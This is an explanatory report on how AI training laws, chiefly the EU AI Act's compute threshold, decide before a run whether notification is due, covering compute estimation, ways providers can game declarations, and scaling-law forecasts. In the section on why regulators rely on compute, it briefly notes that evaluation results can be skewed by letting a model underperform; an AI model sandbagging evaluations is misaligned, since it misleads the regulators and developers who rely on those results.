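# Which tests for AI training can be applied before a run starts, and how laws handle triggers known only afterwards

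## What makes a training test usable before the run starts?

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed architecture. A training run is a computation that adjusts those numbers. The computer gives the model examples, compares each output with the desired one and changes the parameters slightly so that the next output comes closer. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

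A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, each a single addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a study of how regulators use such counts, gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size at which the strictest European duties begin, would take more than fifty thousand of those chips a week at that speed.

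Loss measures a model's prediction error on given data, and training reduces it. Capability is what the model can do on specified tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a capability gain is the improvement between two points in its development. Developers usually start with pre-training on a huge body of general data. They then do post-training, using methods such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters that they can test or return to.

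Where one training run ends and the next begins depends on how a rule defines a run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start a model's lifecycle at the "large pre-training run" and treat anything the same provider does to the model afterwards as work on the same model. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run much more broadly, as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning. The treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence.

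Laws can impose three kinds of duty on a training run. Under notification, the developer must tell an authority about the run but may start without waiting for an answer. Under authorization, the developer must wait for the authority's approval before starting. Under prohibition, the run is banned. The European Union's AI Act uses notification. The MIRI draft leaves small runs unrestricted, requires approval for medium-sized ones and bans the largest.

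A duty to ask permission before acting cannot depend only on what the act produces. Suppose a statute required permission for every training run that yields a model able to break into computer networks. When the developer must decide whether to apply, there is no model to test. The developer can guess, but if it wrongly guesses that the model will lack this ability, it will discover that it needed permission only after training the model without it.

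### Three conditions

A test that works in advance, called an ex ante test, must meet three conditions: the developer can answer it from the training plan, the answer stays the same during the run or changes only rarely and visibly, and someone outside the company can check the answer.

Two of these have a close precedent in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study meant to guide that state's legislation. It lists "determination time", measurability and external verifiability among the things to weigh in choosing any threshold. A developer may estimate compute before training, if only for its own budget, but evaluation results exist only after development, and the effect on society only after release. The report notes that a legislator can hardly expect a developer to have handled its training data in a certain way if the developer learns only after release that the law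 covers it. On external verifiability, it cites an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and many did not comply.

California then wrote much the same criteria into statute. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must review the law's definitions every year and consider how well a person can tell "before beginning to train or deploy" a model whether the law covers them. It must also favour definitions that are simple to apply and that outside parties can verify.

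Both lists should also include stability, meaning that a test's answer stays the same as plans change. A developer who honestly answers "no" in March may be doing something in August that would have required a "yes". The European Commission addresses this by expecting a provider whose estimate falls below the threshold to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute throughout training and afterwards. A test whose answer can change is still usable if someone has a duty to notice the change.

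Meeting all three conditions does not make a test a good one. California's additional rules for "large" developers apply to those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. That figure is known before any run, fixed for the year and open to audit, but it does not measure anything about the run itself.

### Seven candidate tests

When a model answers a question, the computer makes a forward pass, running the input through the model to produce an output. In ordinary training, a backward pass follows, which uses the error in the output to calculate how each weight should change, and an algorithm called the optimizer then applies the changes. Many optimizers also keep running averages for every weight, which are stored as the optimizer state. A law could base its test for training on the backward pass, the optimizer's update, the stored optimizer state, or the lasting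 change in the weights.

| Test | Answerable from the plan? | Stable during the run? | Open to outside checking? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward passes | Yes | Yes, unless the method changes | With access to the code or monitoring of the chips | Catches a student's exercise |
| Stored optimizer state | Yes | Until the developer deletes it | With access to memory or saved files | Some methods keep little or none |
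| Lasting weight changes | Yes, if the developer means to keep the result | No: the developer can decide later what to keep | By comparing copies of the weights, once they exist | Catches every small adjustment |
| Planned compute | Yes, as an estimate | Mostly; extensions raise the total | Through chip and data-centre records | Crude proxy for risk |
| Developer's purpose | Yes | No | Poorly, through internal documents | Identical runs can have different purposes |
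| Loss reduction | Only as a forecast | No | With access to the model and test data | Does not show which tasks the model can do |
| Capability gain | Only as a forecast | No | With access to the model | Arrives late |

Tests based on backward passes, optimizer state or permanent weight changes identify training by its mechanism, so a developer can declare whether a run meets them without estimating anything. However, they don't distinguish small runs from large ones. A student who fine-tunes a tiny model on a laptop meets all three tests, just as a frontier laboratory does. The MIRI draft therefore combines a broad definition of training with a compute threshold. Scher and colleagues exempt runs below 10²² FLOP so that hobbyists don't cross the threshold by accident. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to perform that much computation.

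Mechanism tests also misclassify some cases. A researcher can run backward passes only to find out which parts of an input influenced an answer, which leaves the model unchanged. A developer can also change a model without any new backward passes by averaging the weights of two existing models. For such cases, the European Commission counts the compute that went into the merged weights, and the MIRI definition covers "other search/learning methods" as well as gradient methods. Both additions bring more activities under the test, which makes a size threshold more necessary.

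Purpose is an appealing test because the developer knows it from the outset. The European Commission relies on it to some extent, identifying the large pre-training run by the provider's aim of building general capabilities. California's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training and "intends to use" enough compute. This intention is much easier to police because it leaves evidence in orders and budgets, whereas an intention to build something dangerous may leave none. Scher and colleagues avoid having to prove a dangerous intention by drafting a rule that treats unauthorized development beyond the limits as aiming at superintelligence, whatever the developer had in mind.

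Tests of loss and capability measure the outcome of training, so they cannot be applied to a training plan. They are closer than plan-based tests to what concerns legislators, especially the capability test, and a legislature can still define a legal category by outcome. The AI Act's category is models with "high-impact capabilities", and the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model belongs to it. A provider may contest the presumption when it notifies, and the European Commission accepts achieved or forecast benchmark results as part of the argument, but the provider cannot delay notification to wait for a forecast.

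The sources differ on whether compute or capability is easier for outsiders to check. Heim and Koessler rate compute as easier to verify, because a cloud provider can see how heavily a customer uses its chips without seeing the customer's code or data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes that outsiders may be able to reproduce evaluation results, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the developer's hardware. These arguments apply at different times. Once a model is on the market, anyone with access can repeat a benchmark, but nobody can count past operations without records. Before the run, there is no model to examine, but there are contracts for chips and electricity, so Heim and Koessler's argument is stronger for a test applied at that stage.

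### One run on four dates

An imaginary company plans a general-purpose language model. It completes the plan on 1 March, starts training on 1 May, is halfway through pre-training on 1 August and finishes post-training on 1 December. The plan foresees 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under the European threshold of 10²⁵. (All the figures are invented.)

On 1 March the company can apply five of the seven tests. Its training method uses backward passes and an optimizer with stored state. The company intends to keep the weights, has estimated the compute, and its purpose is to build a commercial writing assistant. For the other two tests, loss and capability, it has only forecasts.

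By the evening of 1 May, the three mechanism tests give a confirmed "yes", although the computation has so far produced nothing useful. The planned compute and purpose are still as declared. The first loss readings are close to 11.5 on the usual scale, which is about what a model would score by guessing evenly among 100,000 word fragments. The model does no better than chance on the capability tests.

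On 1 August the answer to the mechanism tests is still "yes". Loss has fallen to 2.1, mostly in the early weeks. A checkpoint solves 20 percent of a set of programming problems, which is the first real evidence about capability. Encouraged by this, the team adds a reinforcement-learning phase of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The expected total rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which changes the answer to the compute test months before the company performs the extra operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company now has two weeks to notify. It has also changed the run's purpose and now wants an autonomous programmer.

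On 1 December, the re-estimated compute total is 1.2 × 10²⁵. The weights have changed, and the company's logs record the backward passes. But the company has deleted the optimizer state, so an inspector who checked only for that would find no sign of training. The declared purpose is still to build the autonomous programmer. Loss on ordinary text has dropped only to 2.0, because reinforcement learning rewards solving problems, not predicting text, but the programming score has jumped to 65 percent. If the law had required permission for any run that raises this score above 50 percent, the company would not have learned that it needed permission until the last weeks of the work.

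### Why regulators settle for compute

Planned compute is the only test in the comparison that reflects scale and can still be answered on 1 March. Heim and Koessler reach a similar judgement, crediting training compute with six useful features: it tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to reduce without weakening the model, is "measurable before development and deployment", can be verified by outsiders, and rises with cost, so that small firms stay below the line. Being measurable in advance matters most here, and it is practical because a large run costs millions of dollars and ties up scarce chips, so the company has to estimate its compute anyway.

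Capability evaluations and effective compute are alternatives to a raw compute count, but neither is available before a run starts. Evaluations can take place only during and after development, and a company can influence the results by choosing favourable tests or letting the model underperform. Effective compute, which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms, would reflect a model's capability more accurately, but the adjustment depends on measured performance, so it also has to wait until the model can be tested.

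Compute is a weak measure of danger. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy" because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and on others a smooth fall in loss has come with an apparent jump in ability. How much harm a capable model does depends on who uses it and how well society can defend itself. A compute threshold can also catch harmless models. The European Commission gives examples of systems for transcribing speech, playing chess or modelling the weather, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is ten times its indicative figure for a general-purpose model, and each too narrow to be one.

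*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the researcher Sara Hooker's view that fixed compute limits are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what a threshold should do. They would use compute as an initial filter that triggers notification and closer study, and the results of that study would determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. Cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. This is a good argument for requiring notification but a much weaker one for bans, because no later study would correct the filter's errors.

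The filter also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, training a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP now would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, well below the European threshold if it stays the same.

Training thresholds also miss the compute spent on inference, when people use the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold might match one above it if its operator lets it work much longer on each problem. A model of GPT-4's level could probably not make good use of a hundred-thousandfold increase in inference, but laboratories are quickly raising such limits. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could, with heavy inference, match one trained with 10²⁶. It still keeps compute thresholds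 as a pre-screen at the training stage. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* tentatively suggests adding a second, lower threshold for models whose post-training prepares them to benefit from long inference. A developer could declare this before the run if it had already decided on its post-training, which the company in the example had not.

Capability is still hard to know before a run starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for an international power to pause AI training, keeps compute as the primary trigger and uses capability evaluations of finished models to adjust the threshold for later ones.

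Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge more openly that a compute limit is a compromise. They write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. They therefore use compute as a proxy and set the limit low to be cautious, proposing to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute already used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

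## How is planned compute declared, and how can the declaration be gamed?

A company planning a large training run for the European market has to work out in advance whether it must report the run. Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52(1) requires the provider to notify the European Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at the latest, after the model passes that threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Because of the last phrase, a developer can apply the test to a planned run.

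The reason is in recital 112, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Training takes considerable planning and developers allocate compute upfront, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. The European Commission goes further in its guidelines of July 2025. Since planning and allocation come before the large pre-training run, it expects providers to estimate the model's total cumulative compute before they start that run. Providers whose estimate is above the threshold have two weeks to notify the Commission, while those below it send nothing and keep monitoring.

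A provider might prefer not to estimate its planned compute, but the Commission reads "known" to include what the provider "can reasonably foresee". Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats a person as knowing what a reasonable person in that position would have found out. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle whether "known" includes constructive knowledge.

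In the notice, the provider gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explains how it arrived at the estimate, including any approximations. Providers upload the notice through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

These rules appear not to have changed in 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the provisions on general-purpose models continue as planned. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official online text consolidated to 27 July 2026, shows no amendment and keeps the two-week rule. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary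 legislation, but does not appear to have done so. It also does not seem to have revised its guidelines, since in May 2026 the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 text.

### Two formulas and a worked example

Providers may estimate compute from the model's design or from the chips that will train it. For large language models of the ordinary dense kind, in which every parameter takes part in every calculation, the design formula is

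C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that the model reads (a fragment read twice counts twice). The factor of six comes from the two passes of ordinary training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, explain that a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token and a backward pass about four. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, though the views are their own, and Lennart Heim of Heim and Koessler is one of them. Some models send each token through only part of the network, and for these P should include only the parameters that are active.

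The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the duration of the run in seconds, H is the peak number of operations per second that one chip can perform, and U is the fraction of that peak that the chips achieve on average.

By the design formula, a planned model with 120 billion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) = 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is about 6 percent below the 10²⁵ threshold, so the provider has nothing to report. The European Commission accepts any estimation method if, in the provider's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A true value 30 percent above this estimate would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the threshold. With the same margin of error, any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP can fall below the threshold when the true value is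 above it.

The margin applies to the estimate and does not raise the threshold. A model whose actual total exceeds 10²⁵ is subject to the presumption whatever its provider predicted. The provider must notify once it foresees that the total will exceed the threshold, which may happen only when the run is well under way.

Small omissions can matter here. The design formula leaves out the extra work of relating each token to the others in a long text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10²⁵ with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, and reasonably call the difference small. But the same correction would raise the 120-billion-parameter model to almost exactly 10²⁵.

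### A two-week notice for a two-week run

Suppose a provider has 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and achieves 40 percent of that peak. Together the chips perform 20,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40, or about 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 14.6 days. At the 50 percent utilisation the Commission assumes in its examples, they need less than twelve days.

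A provider that finishes its estimate just before the run starts, and then takes the full two weeks to notify, would do so after the chips had done 96 percent of the threshold amount of compute. A run on 100,000 H100s, the size that xAI's Memphis cluster reached in July 2024, would pass the threshold in about three days. The delay matters most for runs that only just exceed the threshold and less for the largest models, because their runs usually last two to four months and most of the training remains when the notice arrives.

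The Commission can use the words "without delay" to argue against such a provider, since two weeks is the maximum and a company with a finished estimate has little reason to wait. It is less clear when the provider "knows". Erben and colleagues list the stages at which a developer's knowledge becomes more certain. Three to twelve months before training, a developer planning its infrastructure has only an approximate model size and a ceiling on available compute. Two to six weeks before, it runs scaling experiments, which are small trial runs used to predict how the large one will behave. Shortly before the start, it commits the chips and fixes the configuration. Erben and colleagues recommend notification at this last stage, but they date it inconsistently, placing it three to four weeks before training in one passage, one to three weeks in another, and between a few days and two weeks in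 a table. If it falls only a few days before training, a provider that took the full two weeks to notify would do so after the run had begun.

A firmer rule would require notice at least, say, two weeks before the start of any run above the threshold. This would still be notification, not authorization, but legislators would have to amend Article 52. Erben and colleagues propose adding a report when training is complete and another when the model is final. They admit that the first notice may be of limited use for assessing risk, since it comes before the model is trained.

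### What goes into the count

Under Recital 111, cumulative compute includes compute used for activities and methods intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation (producing training material with an AI model) and fine-tuning. The European Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and then lists exceptions. Erben and colleagues start from a narrower principle, counting operations that update the final model's parameters or create training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

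| Compute spent on | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could reuse the data |
| Publicly accessible synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count if other models could reuse the data |
| Models whose weights the developer merges | Counts | Counts, with a shared base model counted once |
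| Training a parent model for distillation | Does not count | Does not count, but producing its outputs for the new model does |
| Training reward models and similar helpers | Does not count | Counts only if the two models train each other |
| Failed experiments | Does not count | Does not count |

Distillation means training a model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, parent model. A reward model scores answers so that reinforcement learning can favour the better ones.

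The sharpest disagreement is over whether to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would leave it out because developers can store and reuse the data like any other dataset, and because an auditor can hardly tell which model produced it. They acknowledge that recital 111 names synthetic data generation. The Commission follows the recital and counts the compute for all 100 samples if a developer generates 100 and trains on the best 10. The Commission's reading of the law is better, but it relies on records that only the developer has.

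### Estimates placed just under the line

A provider can often declare a low compute figure without stating anything false. Erben and colleagues put the utilisation of chips in language-model training between 20 and 60 percent. For 20,000 H100s running for 15 days, that range gives anything from 5.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips also calculate about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a provider that trains in 8-bit but enters the 16-bit peak speed in the formula halves its total. The Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so a provider can't give 8-bit operations less weight, but this rule doesn't stop it from entering the wrong peak. Erben and colleagues would require the peak for the format in use and, where a chip handles several formats at once, the peak for the smallest one.

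Providers have more room to game the declaration if they can choose how to estimate compute. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the hardware and design estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose requiring providers to report both estimates and applying the threshold to the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one method gives 8.5 × 10²⁴ and the other 1.19 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold, so the provider must notify. An annex to the same study instead prescribes the harmonic mean, which gives 9.92 × 10²⁴, so the provider need not notify. A rule would have to specify which mean to use, because the choice can decide whether a provider near the threshold must notify.

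Averaging limits the choice of method but does not reduce the error margin. A simpler remedy is to require notice whenever the upper end of the provider's own error range crosses the threshold. With a 30 percent margin, the duty would begin at an estimate of about 7.7 × 10²⁴. Some providers would then aim just below that figure, but if their estimates were accurate to within the margin, their models would stay below 10²⁵. The drawback is that the Commission would receive notices about some models that never cross the threshold.

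Erben and colleagues argue that even an estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ makes little difference when thresholds are set at factors of ten. This is reasonable if the purpose is to find the few largest models in the world. It is less convincing for a company at 9.4 × 10²⁴, which has no duty to notify if it stays below the threshold but takes on a list of duties if it crosses it.

### Extending, splitting and merging runs

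A provider could finish a run under the threshold, release the model and resume training later. The guidelines largely prevent this when one company is responsible, because they add the compute from later work by the provider or on its behalf to the same model's total. Calling the first part of the run an experiment doesn't exclude its compute if the weights carry over, because the Commission counts the compute used to produce any existing weights a developer starts from.

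The case is harder when two independent companies train the same model in turn. Suppose one trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another takes the weights and adds 4 × 10²⁴. Neither has performed 10²⁵ operations. Under the rule on existing weights, the total would seem to be 1.2 × 10²⁵, but the guidelines deal separately with modifications by another company, and the second company may not know how much compute the first one used. Erben and colleagues would require notice once it is reasonably certain that the original training and the enhancement together will exceed the threshold. This can only work if the first company discloses its compute total to anyone who builds on the weights.

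A developer can also train several models side by side and then merge them. Suppose it spends 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a base model, copies it three times and trains each copy with a further 3 × 10²⁴. Each copy's total, including the base, is 7 × 10²⁴. Erben and colleagues count the base once and each branch in full, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁵ for the merged model, so splitting the training does not keep it under the threshold. The Commission also includes the compute behind merged weights but does not explain how to treat a shared base. If the three branches took only 10²⁴ each, the total would be 7 × 10²⁴ counting the base once and 1.5 × 10²⁵ counting it three times. A sentence in the guidelines could settle this, and counting the base once is the more accurate reading because the developer trained it only once.

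Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest component when a developer combines separately trained models into a larger network whose parts specialise in different inputs. Ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would then count as 10²⁵ rather than 10²⁶. They concede that developers could use this to hide compute, and would revisit it if evidence of that appeared. The Commission's rule has no such exception and is harder to exploit.

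The remaining gap is a product that keeps several models separate and sends each question to the most suitable one. Erben and colleagues do not add up the models' compute in this case, because no parameters change and such a group rarely does anything that its members cannot do alone. If that stops being true, a law could count models that a provider offers together as one model. For now, this would burden many ordinary products for little gain.

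### Reinforcement learning with no fixed length

The amount of data for pre-training is planned, so D in the design formula is known in advance. For reinforcement learning it may not be, because a developer may continue for as long as the model keeps improving. Generating attempts also takes much of the compute in reinforcement learning, and the design formula leaves this out if D includes only the tokens used for updates. Erben and colleagues give an extreme example in AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP on search and about 10¹¹ on learning from the move. An estimate based on the learning step alone would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute. They count the search as training compute because it depended on the state of the model at that moment.

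Post-training now takes a larger share of compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on chosen examples took about 1 percent of pre-training compute for Llama 3.1 405B, whereas post-training took roughly 20 percent of the total compute budget for DeepSeek-R1. If post-training also took 20 percent of the total for the 120-billion-parameter model, its 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training would imply a total of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider could therefore declare its post-training undecided and start below the threshold, even if its plan would almost certainly cross it.

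One of the study's proposals would widen this gap. Erben and colleagues suggest letting providers leave out operations that together make up less than 20 percent of total compute, unless the authority asks for them. A provider that used 19 percent of a model's compute for reinforcement learning could then report 9.4 × 10²⁴ when the true total was nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵. The Commission did not adopt this exemption.

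For models that developers update continuously, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notification when the provider commits to a training regime that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. A declared ceiling would make this rule more precise. The provider would state the most compute it might spend on all post-training, include that figure in its estimate, and file a new notice before exceeding it. A provider unwilling to name a ceiling would have to notify. A provider could still name a ceiling that is too low, but the chip logs would show if it went over. An inspector would have no such figure to check against the logs if the plan had no end date.

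### Compute that falls outside the count

The largest exclusion is the parent model in distillation. A company could train a parent with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, distil it into a smaller model with 5 × 10²⁴ and sell only the smaller one, which stays under the threshold. The company would have to notify the Commission about the parent if it sold that too, but the case for requiring notice is weaker if the parent stays inside the company. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Commission therefore expects notice of training "with a view to placing the model on the market", so the declaration depends on the company's intention, which can change after the run.

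Adding the parent's compute to every model distilled from it would be clumsy. One parent may be used to distill ten models, and Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to convert capability gained from another model into a share of that model's compute. It would be simpler to require notice of the parent's own run, whether or not the company plans to release the parent. That would go beyond the present Act, which regulates models on the market.

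Compute used to generate public synthetic data is excluded because nobody may be able to distinguish such data from other public text. But a developer can use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate data, publish it and then train on it without counting those operations. Many companies will avoid doing this because publishing the data also gives it to competitors. A rule could limit the exclusion to data that somebody else generated, since a developer knows what it generated itself.

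Reward models and other helper models are currently a smaller concern. For Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, Erben and colleagues calculate that training on preferred and rejected answers took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training. But if the law never counts helper models, a developer could shift work into ever larger ones.

Providers may also leave out recomputation, which means repeating part of the forward pass to save memory. A run that repeats every forward pass performs about eight operations per parameter per token, but only six count. A provider starting from raw chip activity can therefore deduct a quarter of it. The deduction is legitimate, but outsiders cannot check it without the logs.

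Requiring developers to report excluded compute alongside counted compute would deal with much of this. The excluded compute still would not count towards the threshold, but the authority would notice if it grew. The Commission has already reserved the right to change its list of exclusions. Erben and colleagues warn that a change between the start of a run and the model's release can disrupt a plan that was lawful when the developer made it, so new definitions should apply only to runs that start after the change.

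### Blanket declarations

Some companies may prefer to declare too much. A developer could report every run as "above 10²⁵", or file one notice for a year's work, and the authority would not learn which runs deserved attention. The AI Act discourages this to some extent, because notification leads to duties of evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The deterrent is weak for a company that already has these duties for another model.

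Too many notices would also strain the regulator. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates up to August 2026. Their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. They recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, partly so that the regulator could examine the models above it.

A useful notice needs more than a compute figure and a description of the method. Erben and colleagues would add the number and type of chips for each phase, the expected utilisation and number format, the shortest and longest planned duration, and a timetable with milestones. With these details, the authority can repeat the calculation. Each notice should also identify a single run and lapse if that run does not start within a stated time. Otherwise, a company could stockpile old notices and choose among them later.

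### Checking declared and undeclared runs

For a declared run, Erben and colleagues would first compare the hardware estimate with the design estimate, and perhaps with a third based on energy use. They treat a more than tenfold discrepancy as evidence of a breach. This test would expose a crude lie, but most of the methods described above change the total by a factor of two or less, and honest estimates can differ by that much too. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing a company's own figures cannot detect fraud if the figures are consistent.

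Cloud companies could supply independent evidence. For billing and maintenance, they already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected. A regulator could use these records to calculate an upper limit on the customer's training compute. The method is weaker where the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group, and a determined developer could divide its work among several clouds. Obtaining the records is also legally difficult, because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe and the Act gives the Commission no clear power over them. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version in which developers ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them as proof.

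Providers of general-purpose models must generally record their training compute, training time and energy use, and give the Commission these records on request. This duty also covers models below 10²⁵ FLOP, although the Commission explains that the Act exempts some of those released under a free and open-source licence. For models that aren't exempt, the Commission could use the records to check an estimate that never led to a notice. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's account says the requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation, monitoring after release and summaries of training data, and doesn't mention compute estimates.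 Providers can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, which gives them some reason not to invent their assumptions afterwards.

Undeclared runs are harder to find because the regulator does not know where to look. Erben and colleagues discuss making cloud companies identify their large customers, as banks do under money-laundering rules, and mapping large clusters from company announcements, chip sales, energy use and satellite images. Their model for the map is a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, which required companies to report clusters with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. That cutoff would miss smaller clusters that can still reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The 20,000 chips in the example above have a fifth of that peak and reach the threshold in about 15 days. A register would have to start at about 3,250 H100s to include every cluster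 that could reach it in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation.

Regulators could also compare a model's test results with its declared compute, since a model that performs far better than expected may have used more than declared. Such a result can justify an inquiry but proves little by itself, because a small amount of extra training can raise scores sharply. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used only about 2 percent of its original compute. Logs built into the chips would be much stronger evidence, but the technology is not ready and would need cooperation from governments and chipmakers around the world.

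Employees are a more immediate source, since they may know of a run the company never declared or a planned reinforcement-learning phase missing from the estimate. The EU's whistleblower directive already covers reports of breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for staff of both AI developers and cloud companies.

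## Can loss or capability be forecast well enough to trigger a duty?

The provider of the 120-billion-parameter model can start training without notifying anyone because the planned compute is just under the European threshold, but the finished model may still match larger ones. A law that required notice of such a model before the run would have to use the scores the developer expects. A rule that requires notice if the model solves 60 percent of a set of problems can be applied only after training, but a rule that requires notice if the developer forecasts that score can be applied beforehand, because the developer has a forecast, or could have one, when the plan is complete.

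The new wording solves only the problem of timing. The forecast must also be accurate enough for the duty to fall mostly on the right runs, and someone outside the company must be able to repeat it. Developers already make forecasts for their own purposes by fitting a curve to small trial runs and extending it to the size they plan to build. This works much better for loss than for task scores, and worst for the gains from reinforcement learning.

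### Two fits of the same experiments

Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the final pre-training loss, N is the number of parameters (P in the compute formula) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited data. A and B scale these two terms, while a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. If a is 0.34, doubling the number of parameters cuts A/N^a by about 21 percent.

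Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and fitted the same formula again. For 120 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens, the two sets of constants give different losses:

| Fit | E | A | a | B | b | Forecast loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.69 + 0.070 + 0.087 = 1.85 |
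| Re-fit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.817 + 0.068 + 0.033 = 1.92 |

Besiroglu and colleagues trace the poor fit to an optimisation program that stopped before finding the best values, and the original team confirmed this. Rounding does not explain the gap, since the more exact constants in the original paper's source files give 1.84.

Most of the loss is E, which no developer can reduce. The reducible part is 0.16 in the original fit and 0.10 in the re-fit, so a difference of 0.07 is large by comparison. According to the re-fit, a developer that kept the same ratio of tokens to parameters would need several hundred times as much compute to lower the loss from 1.92 to 1.85. If a law required notice for any model with a forecast loss below 1.88, the provider would have to notify under the original fit but not under the re-fit.

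Both fits also extrapolate far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had about 16 billion parameters and whose longest runs used 500 billion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula's forecasts get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the target run widens. The formula is mainly used to choose the best balance between model size and data, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the formula's recommendations for this balance are robust. A formula can be accurate enough for planning a budget but too imprecise for a legal threshold.

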